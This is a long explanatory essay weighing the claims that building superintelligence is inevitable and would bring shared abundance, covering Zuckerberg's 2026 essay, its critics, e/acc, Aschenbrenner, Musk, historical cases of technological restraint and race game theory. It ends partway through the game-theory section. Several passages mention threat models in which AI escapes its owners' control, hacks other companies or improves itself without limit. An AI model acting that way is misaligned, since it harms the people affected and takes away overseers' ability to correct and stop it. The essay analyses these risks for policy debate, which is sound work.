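# Is racing to build superintelligence inevitable, and would it bring abundance for all? How to judge the arguments

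## What the argument claims, who makes it, and how it can be tested

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work. CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence* (2026) calls it a "theoretical" form of AI, though several large technology companies are spending heavily to build it. A nearer milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence might follow soon after AGI, because AI research is a cognitive task that AGI could do. AI would then develop better AI, with each generation speeding up the next, a process called recursive self-improvement.

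Developers who believe in that loop have reason to hurry and to worry about rivals doing the same. In a race, each developer decides how fast and how cautiously to work based on fear that a rival will build superintelligence first. A race can lead to a multipolar world, where several actors hold comparably powerful AI, or a unipolar one, where one holder dominates. Having several holders does not guarantee a balance of power, which exists when actors, human or AI, check one another so that none can overrule the others.

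Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. If it fails badly enough, the result may be loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions they reject. Many who take that prospect seriously want a moratorium, an agreed or self-imposed halt to building superintelligence, usually until stated safety conditions are met.

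Some technology leaders and writers think a halt is both futile and undesirable. Superintelligence is coming whatever anyone decides, they argue, so the sensible course is to make sure that many people have it, and the reward will be wealth for all. Said quickly, this sounds like a single thought. It contains at least five:

1. Someone will build superintelligence.
2. No rival can afford to hold back.
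3. Several holders are safer than one, and leave all parties better off.
4. The output will be vast.
5. That output will reach everyone.

No proponent numbers the claims this way, and most of them hold only some of the five.

### Zuckerberg's version

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, comes closest to asserting the whole list. He first did so in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, an opinion article published in the Wall Street Journal on July 28, 2026. He wrote that the defining question of the age "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it", a line quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026).

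Two weeks later, on August 10, Zuckerberg published a version of about 6,500 words, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. The famous line in the earlier version had set aside the question of whether superintelligence will exist, and in the longer essay he doesn't raise it at all. He writes that people will be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years", and leaves open only who will get access and what they will direct it towards. He assumes Premise 1 without arguing for it.

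He then builds on three principles. The first is that individual empowerment is the source of prosperity. He says major advances have rarely come from established institutions alone, and cites the Wright brothers, who worked in a bicycle shop and believed people could fly. The second is that the primary purpose of superintelligence is invention. A person can ask only so many questions in a day, but there is no limit to the useful things a superintelligence might invent for them, from drugs to better ways of running a shop.

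The third principle, that a balance of power is the foundation of safety, is the most important to the argument. Zuckerberg reasons that people's values conflict, so any single superintelligence would have to put some values ahead of others and could not be benevolent to everyone. He concludes that no amount of technical work can make a lone superintelligence safe, and that safety has to come from many people and businesses whose AI agents compete and check one another. His examples are rival lawyers, cyber defenders and businesses. It is plausible that a single system cannot be benevolent to everyone, but this is not enough to support his conclusion. Many systems might still fail to restrain one another, and technical work might still at least keep a single system from killing people, which people with nearly any values would want.

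Zuckerberg also changes what "alignment" means. The word usually refers to whether a system pursues the intended goals, but he uses it to mean that the system pursues the user's goals rather than the company's. He then argues that people will not adopt agents they cannot trust, so if billions of people are using personal superintelligence agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". He is treating wide adoption as proof of safety, but while people can judge whether an agent plans a good dinner or drafts a decent letter, they are much less able to judge what it would do in a situation that no user has yet put it in.

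Zuckerberg writes that AI is probably "the most competitive industry in history", in which rivals copy innovations within months and even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". He adds that once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that does not let its system direct a substantial amount of computing power towards self-improvement will "inherently fall behind". This is premise 2, but he does not claim that labs can never slow down. He allows that American labs may sometimes have a lead of more than a few months, in which case taking longer over new risks could be the safer choice. He also wants labs to "coordinate and adjust" if a self-improving system shows signs of harmful behavior.

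He words his claim about wealth carefully, saying that the abundance of the future "can be shared by everyone". Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and auction extra computing power, and he forecasts that employment will rise over time.

His requests to government follow from all this:

- Speed up the building of power supply, data centers and chip production, and keep the export controls that deny advanced chips to foreign labs.
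- Avoid any rule that delays American releases, "even by a month". In place of a fixed review period, labs would hand officials intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through its training) and lend them engineers, so that the government could secure critical systems early.
- Leave open-source models alone, foreign ones included. These are models whose key components anyone may examine, modify and build upon.
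- Loosen the American restrictions on training data, and protect distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.
- Against biological and chemical weapons, control the making and distribution of dangerous materials more than the spread of knowledge, and approve new treatments faster.

Meta is giving its board the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and to review each release against them. Zuckerberg urges the other frontier labs to adopt similar structures.

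### What Meta stands to gain, and how readers took it

Much of that list would help Meta. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the day the essay appeared, they wrote, Meta announced a new open-source model, Muse Glimmer, and developer access to a stronger one. Distillation helps a company that is behind learn from a leader's outputs, and quicker construction helps a company that builds data centers. According to *Asshole shrugged*, a hostile commentary in Gazetteer SF, Meta is spending over $65 million to fight AI regulation in the American states.

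Meta's position has also changed with its circumstances. Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* that in July 2025 Zuckerberg laid out the same vision of "personal superintelligence" but cited the risks of advanced AI as a reason for restraint in releasing models. A year later, he called Meta "strongly supportive" of open source and promised to resume releasing "some" models. None of this makes the argument false, but it does mean that Meta would profit from public belief in the argument whether or not it is true, so Zuckerberg's confidence is weak evidence for it.

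Critics attacked Zuckerberg's motive more than his premises. The Week's *Meta: Zuckerberg's plea to liberate AI* collected several of them. Will Oremus of The Atlantic mocked the head of a $1.5 trillion company for presenting it as the "little guy", and Dave Lee of Bloomberg wrote that Meta lacks an all-powerful closed model only because it has failed to build a competitive one. Russell Brandom of TechCrunch complained that Zuckerberg will not acknowledge that technology can have unintended consequences. That is a little unfair, since the essay has long passages on job losses, cyberattacks, bioweapons, tyranny and loss of control. Adam Thierer of National Review, by contrast, welcomed an optimistic voice amid the gloom.

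Three objections apply to the argument itself. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, pointed to recent cases in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies. As Chan and Ortutay report, he asked why Meta thinks it or anyone could control something far more capable, and he called on governments to bring about a pause. His objection challenges premise 3, because a balance among holders depends on the holders being in control.

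It also matters who counts as a holder. Digital Trends' *Mark Zuckerberg wants AI superintelligence in everyone's hands* pointed out that access to Meta's AI will not give users control over its infrastructure, safeguards or limits. If a billion people use agents that run in four companies' data centers, there are only four holders for most purposes that matter to a balance of power. Open-source models would give more control to people with hardware good enough to run them. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, supports open-source AI for much the same protective reasons as Zuckerberg, but told the Associated Press that if everyone ran Meta's designs, only Meta would benefit.

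The third objection concerns the word "superintelligence". Daly, a commentator writing on his own site, notes that Zuckerberg applies it to very different things, including a self-improving system that becomes a hundred times more efficient. Any feature Meta ships can then count as progress towards superintelligence, and whatever the models cannot do can be left to a later version, so there is "no test the claim could fail". Daly is right, and using one meaning throughout the argument would fix the problem. An agent that reads its owner's sleep data and suggests recipes is not AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work, so its arrival would confirm nothing about premise 1.

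### Allies for part of the way

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. One of its founders, writing as beff, bases this goal on physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Beff argues that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, and that life and then intelligence are ways of doing so, so higher forms of intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored". This is the closest the movement's early texts come to premise 1, but it is a weaker claim, because a tendency that operates over cosmic time does not establish whether humans will build superintelligence this decade, or at all. Beff also urges readers to help the process along and not to decelerate it, which makes little sense if nobody can decelerate it. The notes also praise competition because variety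 helps a civilization adapt, but they do not give safety as a reason. On premise 5, e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so a future with machine minds and no people could count as a success.

Leopold Aschenbrenner once worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. Lawfare describes his book-length *Situational Awareness* as arguing that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027, and adds that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. In the chapter on geopolitics, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he applies premise 2 to states, asserting that treaties will not hold because the incentive to break out of them is too strong, and so "the United States must win". He also expects vast output, with growth that might reach tens of percent a year. He rejects premise 3, arguing that one alliance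 of democracies should get well ahead, stay there, and use its lead to impose safety rules on everyone else.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, stresses the last two premises. According to Gulf News' *Elon Musk: AI could usher in an 'age of abundance' for everyone*, he predicted at a White House event on September 29, 2026, that everyone in the world would have better medical care than anyone in the room could then get. He also predicted a "universal high income" well above the subsistence payments people usually associate with a basic income. Earlier in the year he had put future output at "several orders of magnitude" above today's. But he said the money would arrive as checks from the federal government, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Envisions A Future Where "Everyone Can Have A Penthouse" If They Want*. His version of premise 5 is therefore a policy proposal that comes true only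 if a legislature passes it.

The table covers only the texts just named.

| | 1. Someone will build it | 2. No rival can hold back | 3. Several holders are safer | 4. Vast output | 5. Reaches everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | Yes, as a starting point | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, the core of his case | Yes | Yes, given wide access |
| Effective accelerationists | As a long-run tendency | No direct claim | Likes competition, for growth | Yes, for civilization at large | No claim |
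| Aschenbrenner | Takes it for granted | Yes, between states | No, one alliance must lead | Yes | No claim |
| Musk | Takes it for granted | No claim | No claim | Yes | Yes, by government payment |

### Why winning and sharing pull apart

Zuckerberg and Aschenbrenner both tell American policymakers to hurry, but their arguments can't be combined. They rest on opposite assumptions about the winner's advantage, which is how much better off the first developer is than the loser.

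A case for winning the race depends on the first holder of superintelligence gaining a large advantage. Aschenbrenner writes that those who have superintelligence will wield "complete dominance over those who don't", and that a lead of mere months might be decisive. A case for many equal holders depends on the advantage being small. Suppose three labs reach superintelligence two months apart. If two months are decisive, the first lab dominates the other two before they get there, and there is no balance of power. If two months matter little, the three can check one another, but a lab that spends two extra months on safety also loses little, which makes premise 2 much weaker.

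Both claims could be true if a short lead earned a firm a fortune from customers but gave it almost no extra power. Firms would then race for the market while remaining roughly equal in everything else. Zuckerberg's remark about two months fits this reading, since his reason is that people always want to use the most advanced model. But his account of recursive self-improvement conflicts with it. He writes that a self-improving system could in theory get 100 times or more intelligence out of each gigawatt, and so outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computing capacity. For example, a lab with 1 percent of the world's capacity and a hundredfold gain in efficiency would have 100 units of effective computing power, against 99 for the rest of the world.

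Zuckerberg sees the difficulty and offers two ways out. One is the hope that several labs will reach self-improvement at about the same time. The other is that the companies that favor individuals might build enough capacity to keep up in self-improvement and still devote the "significant majority" of that capacity to people's own goals. They would then have to match a rival that may be putting all its capacity into self-improvement, while using less than half of their own.

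The same tension exists between countries. Zuckerberg wants superintelligence for everyone, but he also wants export controls to "slow geopolitical rivals". These aims are consistent if premise 3 is only about holders inside the United States and its allies, with China kept behind. But that reading gives up the idea that power is safest when everyone has it, and it is fairly close to Aschenbrenner's position.

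### Which premise rests on which, and what could refute them

People usually support premise 1 with premise 2, arguing that if everyone fears falling behind, nobody will stop and someone will build superintelligence. But premise 2 could be true and premise 1 false if superintelligence is technically impossible. Premise 1 could also be true without premise 2, if one firm built superintelligence for its own reasons after the others had agreed to stop.

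Premise 3 depends on an assumption missing from the list, that several developers succeed at alignment at once while racing, because a company whose system ignores its instructions does not hold a superintelligence in any useful sense. Premise 4 requires premise 1, or most of it, and a world that comes through the transition intact. Premise 5 requires premise 4 and a mechanism, which Eurasia Review's *Humans Would Have To Adapt To A World Of Abundance* describes in two steps. First, labor costs fall towards zero, so goods become cheap. Second, because many people lose their jobs at the same time, governments or the AI companies pay everyone a dividend. The first step might happen through markets alone, but someone has to decide to pay the dividend.

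Each premise needs different evidence, and it makes sense to test them roughly in order of dependence. The claim of inevitability comes first. Technical or financial stagnation would count against it, as would a record of governments giving up technologies they could have built. The claim also needs a date, such as "in the next few years", because a prediction that something will happen "eventually" can't be proved wrong. The claim about rivals comes next. It concerns incentives, so the right tool is game theory, which sets out what each side gains and loses and checks whether racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. The special case of a race between countries needs separate examination. So does the record of companies and governments that were asked to slow down, since a single developer that held back and kept its place would be a counterexample.

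Premise 3 is harder to test, because no superintelligence exists yet. The evidence comes from models of how competition affects caution, and from experiments in which present-day AI systems supervise one another. The premise fails if racing adds more danger than mutual checking removes. Growth models and productivity figures bear on premise 4. Wages, taxes and the ownership of AI companies bear on premise 5, which claims broad abundance, meaning a large rise in material living standards that reaches nearly everyone and not only the owners of AI. If output soared while incomes stagnated for people who own no AI shares, premise 5 would be false, but premise 4 could still be true.

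The most common mistake is to treat evidence for one premise as evidence for all of them. A chart of rapid progress in AI is some evidence for premise 1 but none for premise 5. The long rise in living standards since the industrial revolution, which Zuckerberg invokes, is some evidence for premises 4 and 5, but it has no bearing on whether several superintelligences would keep the peace. The whole argument is also less likely to be true than any one premise. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about 33 percent. At 90 percent each, the figure is about 59 percent.

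Critics make the same mistake in reverse when they treat evidence that the wealth would go to a few shareholders as evidence that the race can be stopped. The role of the later premises also depends on whether premise 1 is true. If it is, superintelligence will be built anyway, and the claims about safety and abundance can only guide how people prepare for it. If premise 1 is false, those claims have to justify building superintelligence at all, which takes much stronger evidence.

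## Is superintelligence bound to be built?

People who call superintelligence inevitable can mean at least four things. Some mean that physics drives the universe towards greater intelligence. Others mean that discoveries come in a fixed order, whoever makes them, or that the rewards are too large for anyone to turn down. The most common version is the resigned view that someone else will build it if we don't.

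Speakers also tend to blur weaker and stronger versions of the claim. "Someday" is a much weaker claim than "soon". If the first superintelligence appears in 2150, people who called it inevitable in 2026 will have been right, but that would not have been a reason to hurry then. "Someone will build it" is also weaker than "someone will build it in a race". Premise 1 would be true even if governments spent thirty years on safety and then built one system together. Zuckerberg needs both stronger claims, because he advises policymakers about the next few years and assumes that rivals will keep racing.

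### Does physics favor it?

Beff's notes on effective accelerationism take their physics from Jeremy England, who studies how matter organizes itself when energy flows through it. England asked which of two end states a system is more likely to reach when it exchanges heat with its surroundings and an outside force also does work on it, as when lightning sometimes strikes a puddle of chemicals. An end state is more likely if it is closer to thermal equilibrium, if the change leading to it is easier to reverse, and if that change dissipates more energy on average and does so more consistently across different routes. Beff relies on average dissipation, because living things and civilizations turn the energy they capture into waste heat.

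A writer on the forum LessWrong went through the derivation in *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* and found no mistakes. But life often makes no difference to dissipation. If a tree and its soil are sealed off from everything except light and heat, the sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on leaves or on bare ground. Dissipation therefore gives the tree no advantage, and the tree eventually dies and rots. Mercury takes in roughly as much solar energy as the Earth does, and nothing lives there. England's equation also requires an outside source of work, and nobody knows of one for the universe as a whole.

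Thermodynamics also can't tell us when superintelligence would be built, because it can show which way a reaction tends to go but not how fast. For example, it favors the conversion of diamond into graphite under everyday conditions, but the process is too slow to notice.

### Does discovery follow a fixed order?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a more serious case for inevitability in *The future of AI is already written*. They work at Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. They claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses. They compare civilization to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't keep it from reaching the valley floor. Their essay is about AI agents that take over entire jobs, which are closer to AGI than to superintelligence, but the same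 reasoning would apply to superintelligence.

Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminum. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain reportedly ran their first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Kelly (2010) describes how the psychologist Dean Simonton pooled several catalogs of such cases to study the pattern across 1,546 inventions. Barnett and colleagues add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency and bureaucracies that collected taxes. They think AI fits the pattern too. By their estimate, the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and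 OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

This is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had taken up another trade, people would still have had telephones. But nobody was trying to stop Bell, Hall or Whittle. A catalog of things that two people invented independently also necessarily leaves out anything that was never invented.

Simultaneous inventions can be common even when many feasible inventions remain unmade. Suppose that 1,000 inventions are feasible and that each attracts one successful attempt per decade on average, at random. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting random events, about 368 inventions would have no successful attempt in the decade, 368 would have one, and 264 would have two or more. A historian looking back would find 264 simultaneous inventions and might well decide that progress is automatic, even though nobody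 had made 368 others that were just as feasible. Most of those would be made over the next few decades, which supports the claim that a feasible invention will be made someday. But if a ban cut the rate of successful attempts at one invention to a tenth, the chance of it staying unmade for the decade would rise from 37 percent to about 90 percent. When an invention is made depends on how many capable people are trying, and laws, money and reputation all affect that number.

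Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, replies to Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*. He points out that Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on children's toys but never on carts, and that nobody matched an ancient Greek astronomical computer for well over a thousand years. Some historians blame the missing carts on a lack of suitable animals, but Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. Both are cases of long delay, though, since carts did eventually reach Mexico.

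Drago is more convincing about the order in which people develop technologies. People can build bigger shields without first building bigger arrows, so they can choose to develop a defense before the danger arrives. His best example is renewable energy, which governments subsidized for years before it could compete with fossil fuels on price. People can speed up one technology, but holding another back is harder, and the world still burns a great deal of coal. If superintelligence could do its damage the first time anyone builds it, a good alternative on the market would not be enough.

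### Are the rewards too large to refuse?

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge apparent counterexamples to their view. Regulators nearly ended nuclear power in the United States, and nobody has cloned a person. They reply that coal and gas could replace nuclear power, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They argue that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They expect AI to offer such advantages because it could raise productivity in nearly every kind of work, and a country without it would soon fall far behind.

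Drago calls this unfalsifiable because, whenever people give up a technology, Mechanize can say that the technology's advantages were not decisive. The warning is fair, but we can avoid the problem by judging those advantages by what governments and experts expected before anyone knew whether restraint would work.

The incentive to build superintelligence also depends on how dangerous the builder thinks it is, not on economics alone. Katja Grace, a researcher at the AI Impacts project, argued in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people have no real incentive to build something that will probably kill them, however much money it would make if it didn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), likewise argue in its online companion, *Can a technology really be stopped?*, that nobody would enjoy the benefits of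 a superintelligence that kills everyone. This is correct, but it only deters people who accept the danger. A developer who puts the risk at 2 percent still sees an enormous potential reward. The incentive would weaken if evidence of danger convinced more of the people who make the decisions, and strengthen if they came to think that alignment was easy.

"If we don't, someone else will" has a different weakness, which is that it can't be true of every developer at once. It is often true of one company. If a leading lab closed tomorrow, the others would probably reach the same results before long. But if every developer capable of building superintelligence stopped, nobody could build it until a newcomer gathered the staff and the chips. So the claim is a decent reason to think that one firm would achieve little by stopping alone, but a poor reason to think the same of a joint halt. Whether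 each firm would gain by breaking a joint halt is a separate question, which needs a model of the race.

### What happened when people tried restraint

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Some infertile couples and bereaved parents wanted cloned children, and a few doctors promised to produce them. Dozens of countries banned human cloning, and the Council of Europe opened a treaty against it for signature in 1998. The United States never passed a federal ban, and the United Nations managed only a nonbinding declaration. Even so, almost thirty years later there has been no confirmed birth of a human clone. Clonaid, a company with ties to a religious sect, claimed one in 2002 but never produced any evidence. However, this restraint required little sacrifice, because few doctors would risk a patient on a procedure that had produced only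 one live lamb in 277 attempts.

Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants inherit, has a wider appeal because it might rid a family of a genetic disease for good. It became practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise editing tool. In 2015 the organizers of an international scientific summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead before settling questions of safety and public consent, and more than 70 countries prohibit it. In 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, broke this norm by announcing the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China then added the offense to its criminal law. One scientist was able to break the norm, but no industry followed him. That may change, since American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing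 in 2025.

Governments had stronger reasons to want biological weapons, which might kill as many people as a nuclear bomb at a fraction of the cost. President Nixon ended the American offensive program in 1969 without waiting for other countries, partly because his advisers doubted that a nuclear power had much use for such weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling them, but set up no inspections.

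The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built the largest bioweapons program in history. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes, and the whole program employed tens of thousands of people on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed bad meat. Western governments grasped the scale of the program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. For about twenty years, a treaty with no way to check compliance failed to restrain one of its most important members. It had some success elsewhere, as the United States did not rebuild its arsenal and most countries never tried to acquire one.

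Mechanize considers nuclear weapons the most telling example. Nobody prevented the first bomb, and the great powers then built tens of thousands. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and today nine do. Treaties, American security guarantees and controls on uranium and plutonium kept most of the countries that could have built a bomb from doing so, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Limiting the number of owners helps a lot with nuclear weapons, but it would help much less with superintelligence if the first one could escape its owner's control.

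The closest precedent for a moratorium dates from 1974, when leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might include a new pathogen. The experiments stopped. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on precautions, American safety guidelines followed in 1976, and the work resumed under those rules and gave rise to the biotechnology industry. But the halt was short, and it involved a small profession in which most people knew one another and few yet had money at stake.

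### Choosing the cases chooses the verdict

Anyone can get the answer they want from this history by picking the examples. Barnett and colleagues list the printing press, which Catholic monarchies tried to censor, the industrial machinery that Britain tried to keep at home, and the encryption software that the United States tried to restrict in the 1990s. All three efforts failed, the last within five years. Grace lists restrictions that succeeded, many of them regrettable. American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A for decades, although the disease kills around half a million people a year. Yudkowsky and Soares mention restrictions on new drugs, housing, nuclear power and hair styling, for which every American state requires a licensing exam. The exams show that governments can obstruct an activity, but not that rival governments can jointly give up something each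 badly wants.

In all three of Mechanize's examples, one country or bloc tried to hold back something that others were free to use. Protestant printers kept printing, the rest of Europe welcomed British machines, and programmers abroad wrote their own encryption. These cases show that technology spreads despite one-sided restraint. But most advocates of a moratorium want an agreement among all the countries able to build the technology, and none of the three cases involved one.

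The table gives rough judgments on the features that seem to matter most.

| | Quick profit | Military value | Ease of copying | Scarce or conspicuous inputs | Restraint so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small | None | Needs a skilled clinic | No | Has held |
| Heritable gene editing | Modest | None soon | Needs a skilled clinic | No | One known breach |
| Biological weapons | None | Doubtful | Easy once someone has the pathogen | No | One vast secret breach, few owners |
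| Nuclear weapons | None | Overwhelming | Hard | Yes | Failed to prevent, slowed the spread |
| Strong encryption | Large | Considerable | Trivial | No | Collapsed |
| Frontier AI | Very large | Large | Trivial for a finished model, hard for training | Yes, for now | Unsettled |

The pessimists' best argument is that no earlier technology has matched AI in both profits and military value. Companies are already investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centers. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, infers in *Import AI 458* that "some amount of future progress is already locked in". His wording is suitably careful, because the money already spent makes some further progress likely but doesn't guarantee superintelligence. The owners of a finished data center can still choose what to run in it.

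A trained model is a file, so a stolen or published one would spread as encryption software did. Training one is more like enriching uranium, because it takes huge numbers of specialized chips and enough electricity to be hard to hide. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. The Soviet bioweapons program had no comparable bottleneck, and it was easier to hide because a plant that grows anthrax can look very like one that makes vaccines.

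Yudkowsky and Soares base their proposal on this difference. They point out that most people don't own dozens of top-end AI chips, so a ban on developing more advanced AI would hardly affect ordinary life. People could keep today's chatbots, and researchers could keep working on medical AI under supervision. Regulators would monitor large data centers and might require a way to shut them down quickly, as nuclear reactors have. The two admit that off-switches alone would not be enough, since a disaster may come without warning.

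Such a ban would become harder to enforce over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. This makes chips a weaker choke point than uranium. Suppose that superintelligence would take 100,000 chips today and that inspectors can find every cluster of more than 1,000. If efficiency tripled every year, a hidden cluster would be big enough after a little over four years. If the ban also shut down most research, so that efficiency improved by only 30 percent a year, it would take about seventeen and a half years. Inspectors could also lower the threshold, but this would increasingly burden everyone else who uses chips.

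Mechanize concedes more than it may intend to when Barnett and colleagues write that we can't give up a technology entirely but that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". Most people who want a moratorium aren't asking for a permanent one. Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk often treat any force, however small, as irresistible, and so count a temporary delay as no delay at all. A delay of four or seventeen years may be long enough to matter, depending on how quickly alignment research moves.

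### Does believing it help to make it true?

Garrison Lovely, a journalist, admits that he first had to persuade himself that the attempt to replace human labor could be stopped. In *Help me launch Obsolete*, a post about his book on the subject, he writes that the unprecedented resources behind the attempt are the best reason to believe both that it might succeed and that it is unstoppable. Growing public concern about AI and the history of the Nuclear Freeze, the mass movement of the early 1980s against the arms race, changed his mind. He credits the movement with turning President Reagan towards arms control, and concludes that stopping is "ambitious, but eminently achievable". Historians disagree about how much of that turn was due to the Freeze and how much to Mikhail Gorbachev. Reagan was also limiting weapons that both sides already had. Still, he limited a military technology of the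 highest value during a rivalry that many people thought permanent.

According to the publisher's description of Lovely's *Obsolete* (2026), the public lets the project go ahead partly because "we don't think we can stop it". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that a "veneer of inevitability" gives governments an excuse to do nothing. Anthony Aguirre, in his essay *Keep the Future Human*, calls inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate". Drago notes that very few people can push the frontier of AI forward, and that Mechanize ends its essay by advertising for engineers. If the outcome were certain, he says, nobody would need to do anything to bring it about.

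That last criticism fails, because a person can sensibly work to speed up something that is coming anyway, and Mechanize says it wants the benefits sooner. But if hiring engineers brings the date forward, persuading engineers to stay away would push it back.

The general argument is sound for any outcome that depends on what people expect of one another. Imagine ten labs, each willing to stop if it expects at least eight of the other nine to stop. If all ten think the race is unstoppable, none of them stops, and if all ten expect the others to stop, they all do. Their expectations turn out to be correct in both cases, even though the technology and the money are the same. A widespread belief in inevitability is therefore weak evidence that superintelligence is inevitable, since the belief may be causing the behavior that seems to confirm it.

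The Soviet bioweapons program is a real example. Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat before he defected in 1992, said he had believed the Americans were secretly making bioweapons too, until he toured their former sites in 1991. He had spent years racing against a program that no longer existed. But the example also shows the limits of the argument, because the United States had given up its bioweapons and signed a treaty with the Soviets, who kept making theirs anyway. Belief in a halt can persuade labs to stop if they would do so when others did, but it won't stop a lab that intends to cheat, so someone has to inspect the data centers.

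### A dissent inside Meta

On November 22, 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, opened a long post on X with the words "Superintelligence is arriving". A mathematician at Anthropic had just claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's Claude model. Other mathematicians were still checking the proof. Wang took the claim as a sign that AI is now intelligent enough to outdo people in every field but still lacks "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", as TheWrap quoted him. He said it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

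He then complained of "a particular form of lazy thinking within the AI industry", the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem left is how to build it safely. Raj's *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026) quotes the complaint in full. A day later, Wang replied that "this path is not inevitable". ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces the reply.

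Wang still expects superintelligence to be built, since he opens with "Superintelligence is arriving". But he denies that the industry must follow what he calls the "default path", which he thinks ends in a "handover" of society to AI. In the terms used above, he accepts "soon" and rejects "in whatever way the race dictates".

Even that fits poorly with his employer's position. Zuckerberg takes the arrival of superintelligence for granted, which is close to the first half of the thought that Wang calls lazy. Zuckerberg does not share the second half, since he cares at least as much about who gets access as about technical safety. He told Axios in August that he worried more about centralization than about any of the specific risks that others raise, while Wang worries that people will lose control altogether. Yet one line in Zuckerberg's own essay fits Wang's post rather well. He could not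 understand why anyone who expects AI to end most jobs and much of humanity's relevance "would rush to build that future", as Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. The usual answer is that they think someone else will build it if they don't.

Wang presents himself and Zuckerberg as allies. In his follow-up he praised Meta for delaying the launch of its Muse model for months over safety, and cited Zuckerberg's call for labs to spend most of their computing power on serving people and not on self-improvement. Zuckerberg argues that rules that hold up American releases put American leadership at risk, and Meta's own delay is awkward for that argument. A company may reasonably prefer its own delays to the government's, but any harm to American leadership would be much the same. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender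 Control To AI'*, notes that Wang never says whether Meta is on the default path. Wang also doesn't say what Meta would do if its rivals stayed on it.

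## Does self-interest force rivals to race?

Premise 2 claims that no rival can hold back. If that is true, Meta could not leave the default path while its rivals stayed on it. Hunter Ash, a commentator on X, put the claim starkly, writing, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, quotes him and disagrees.

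No one in this dispute denies that labs and countries are racing, but they disagree about why. Rivals might race because each does better by racing whatever the others do, or only because each expects the others to race. In the first case, a promise to stop is useless, since each rival would gain by breaking it. In the second, a promise to stop would be enough to end the race if the rivals believed it.

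### Two games that are easy to confuse

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In the dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whether or not the other stays silent, yet both are better off if both stay silent than if both betray. Game theorists call a choice dominant if it is best whatever the other player does.

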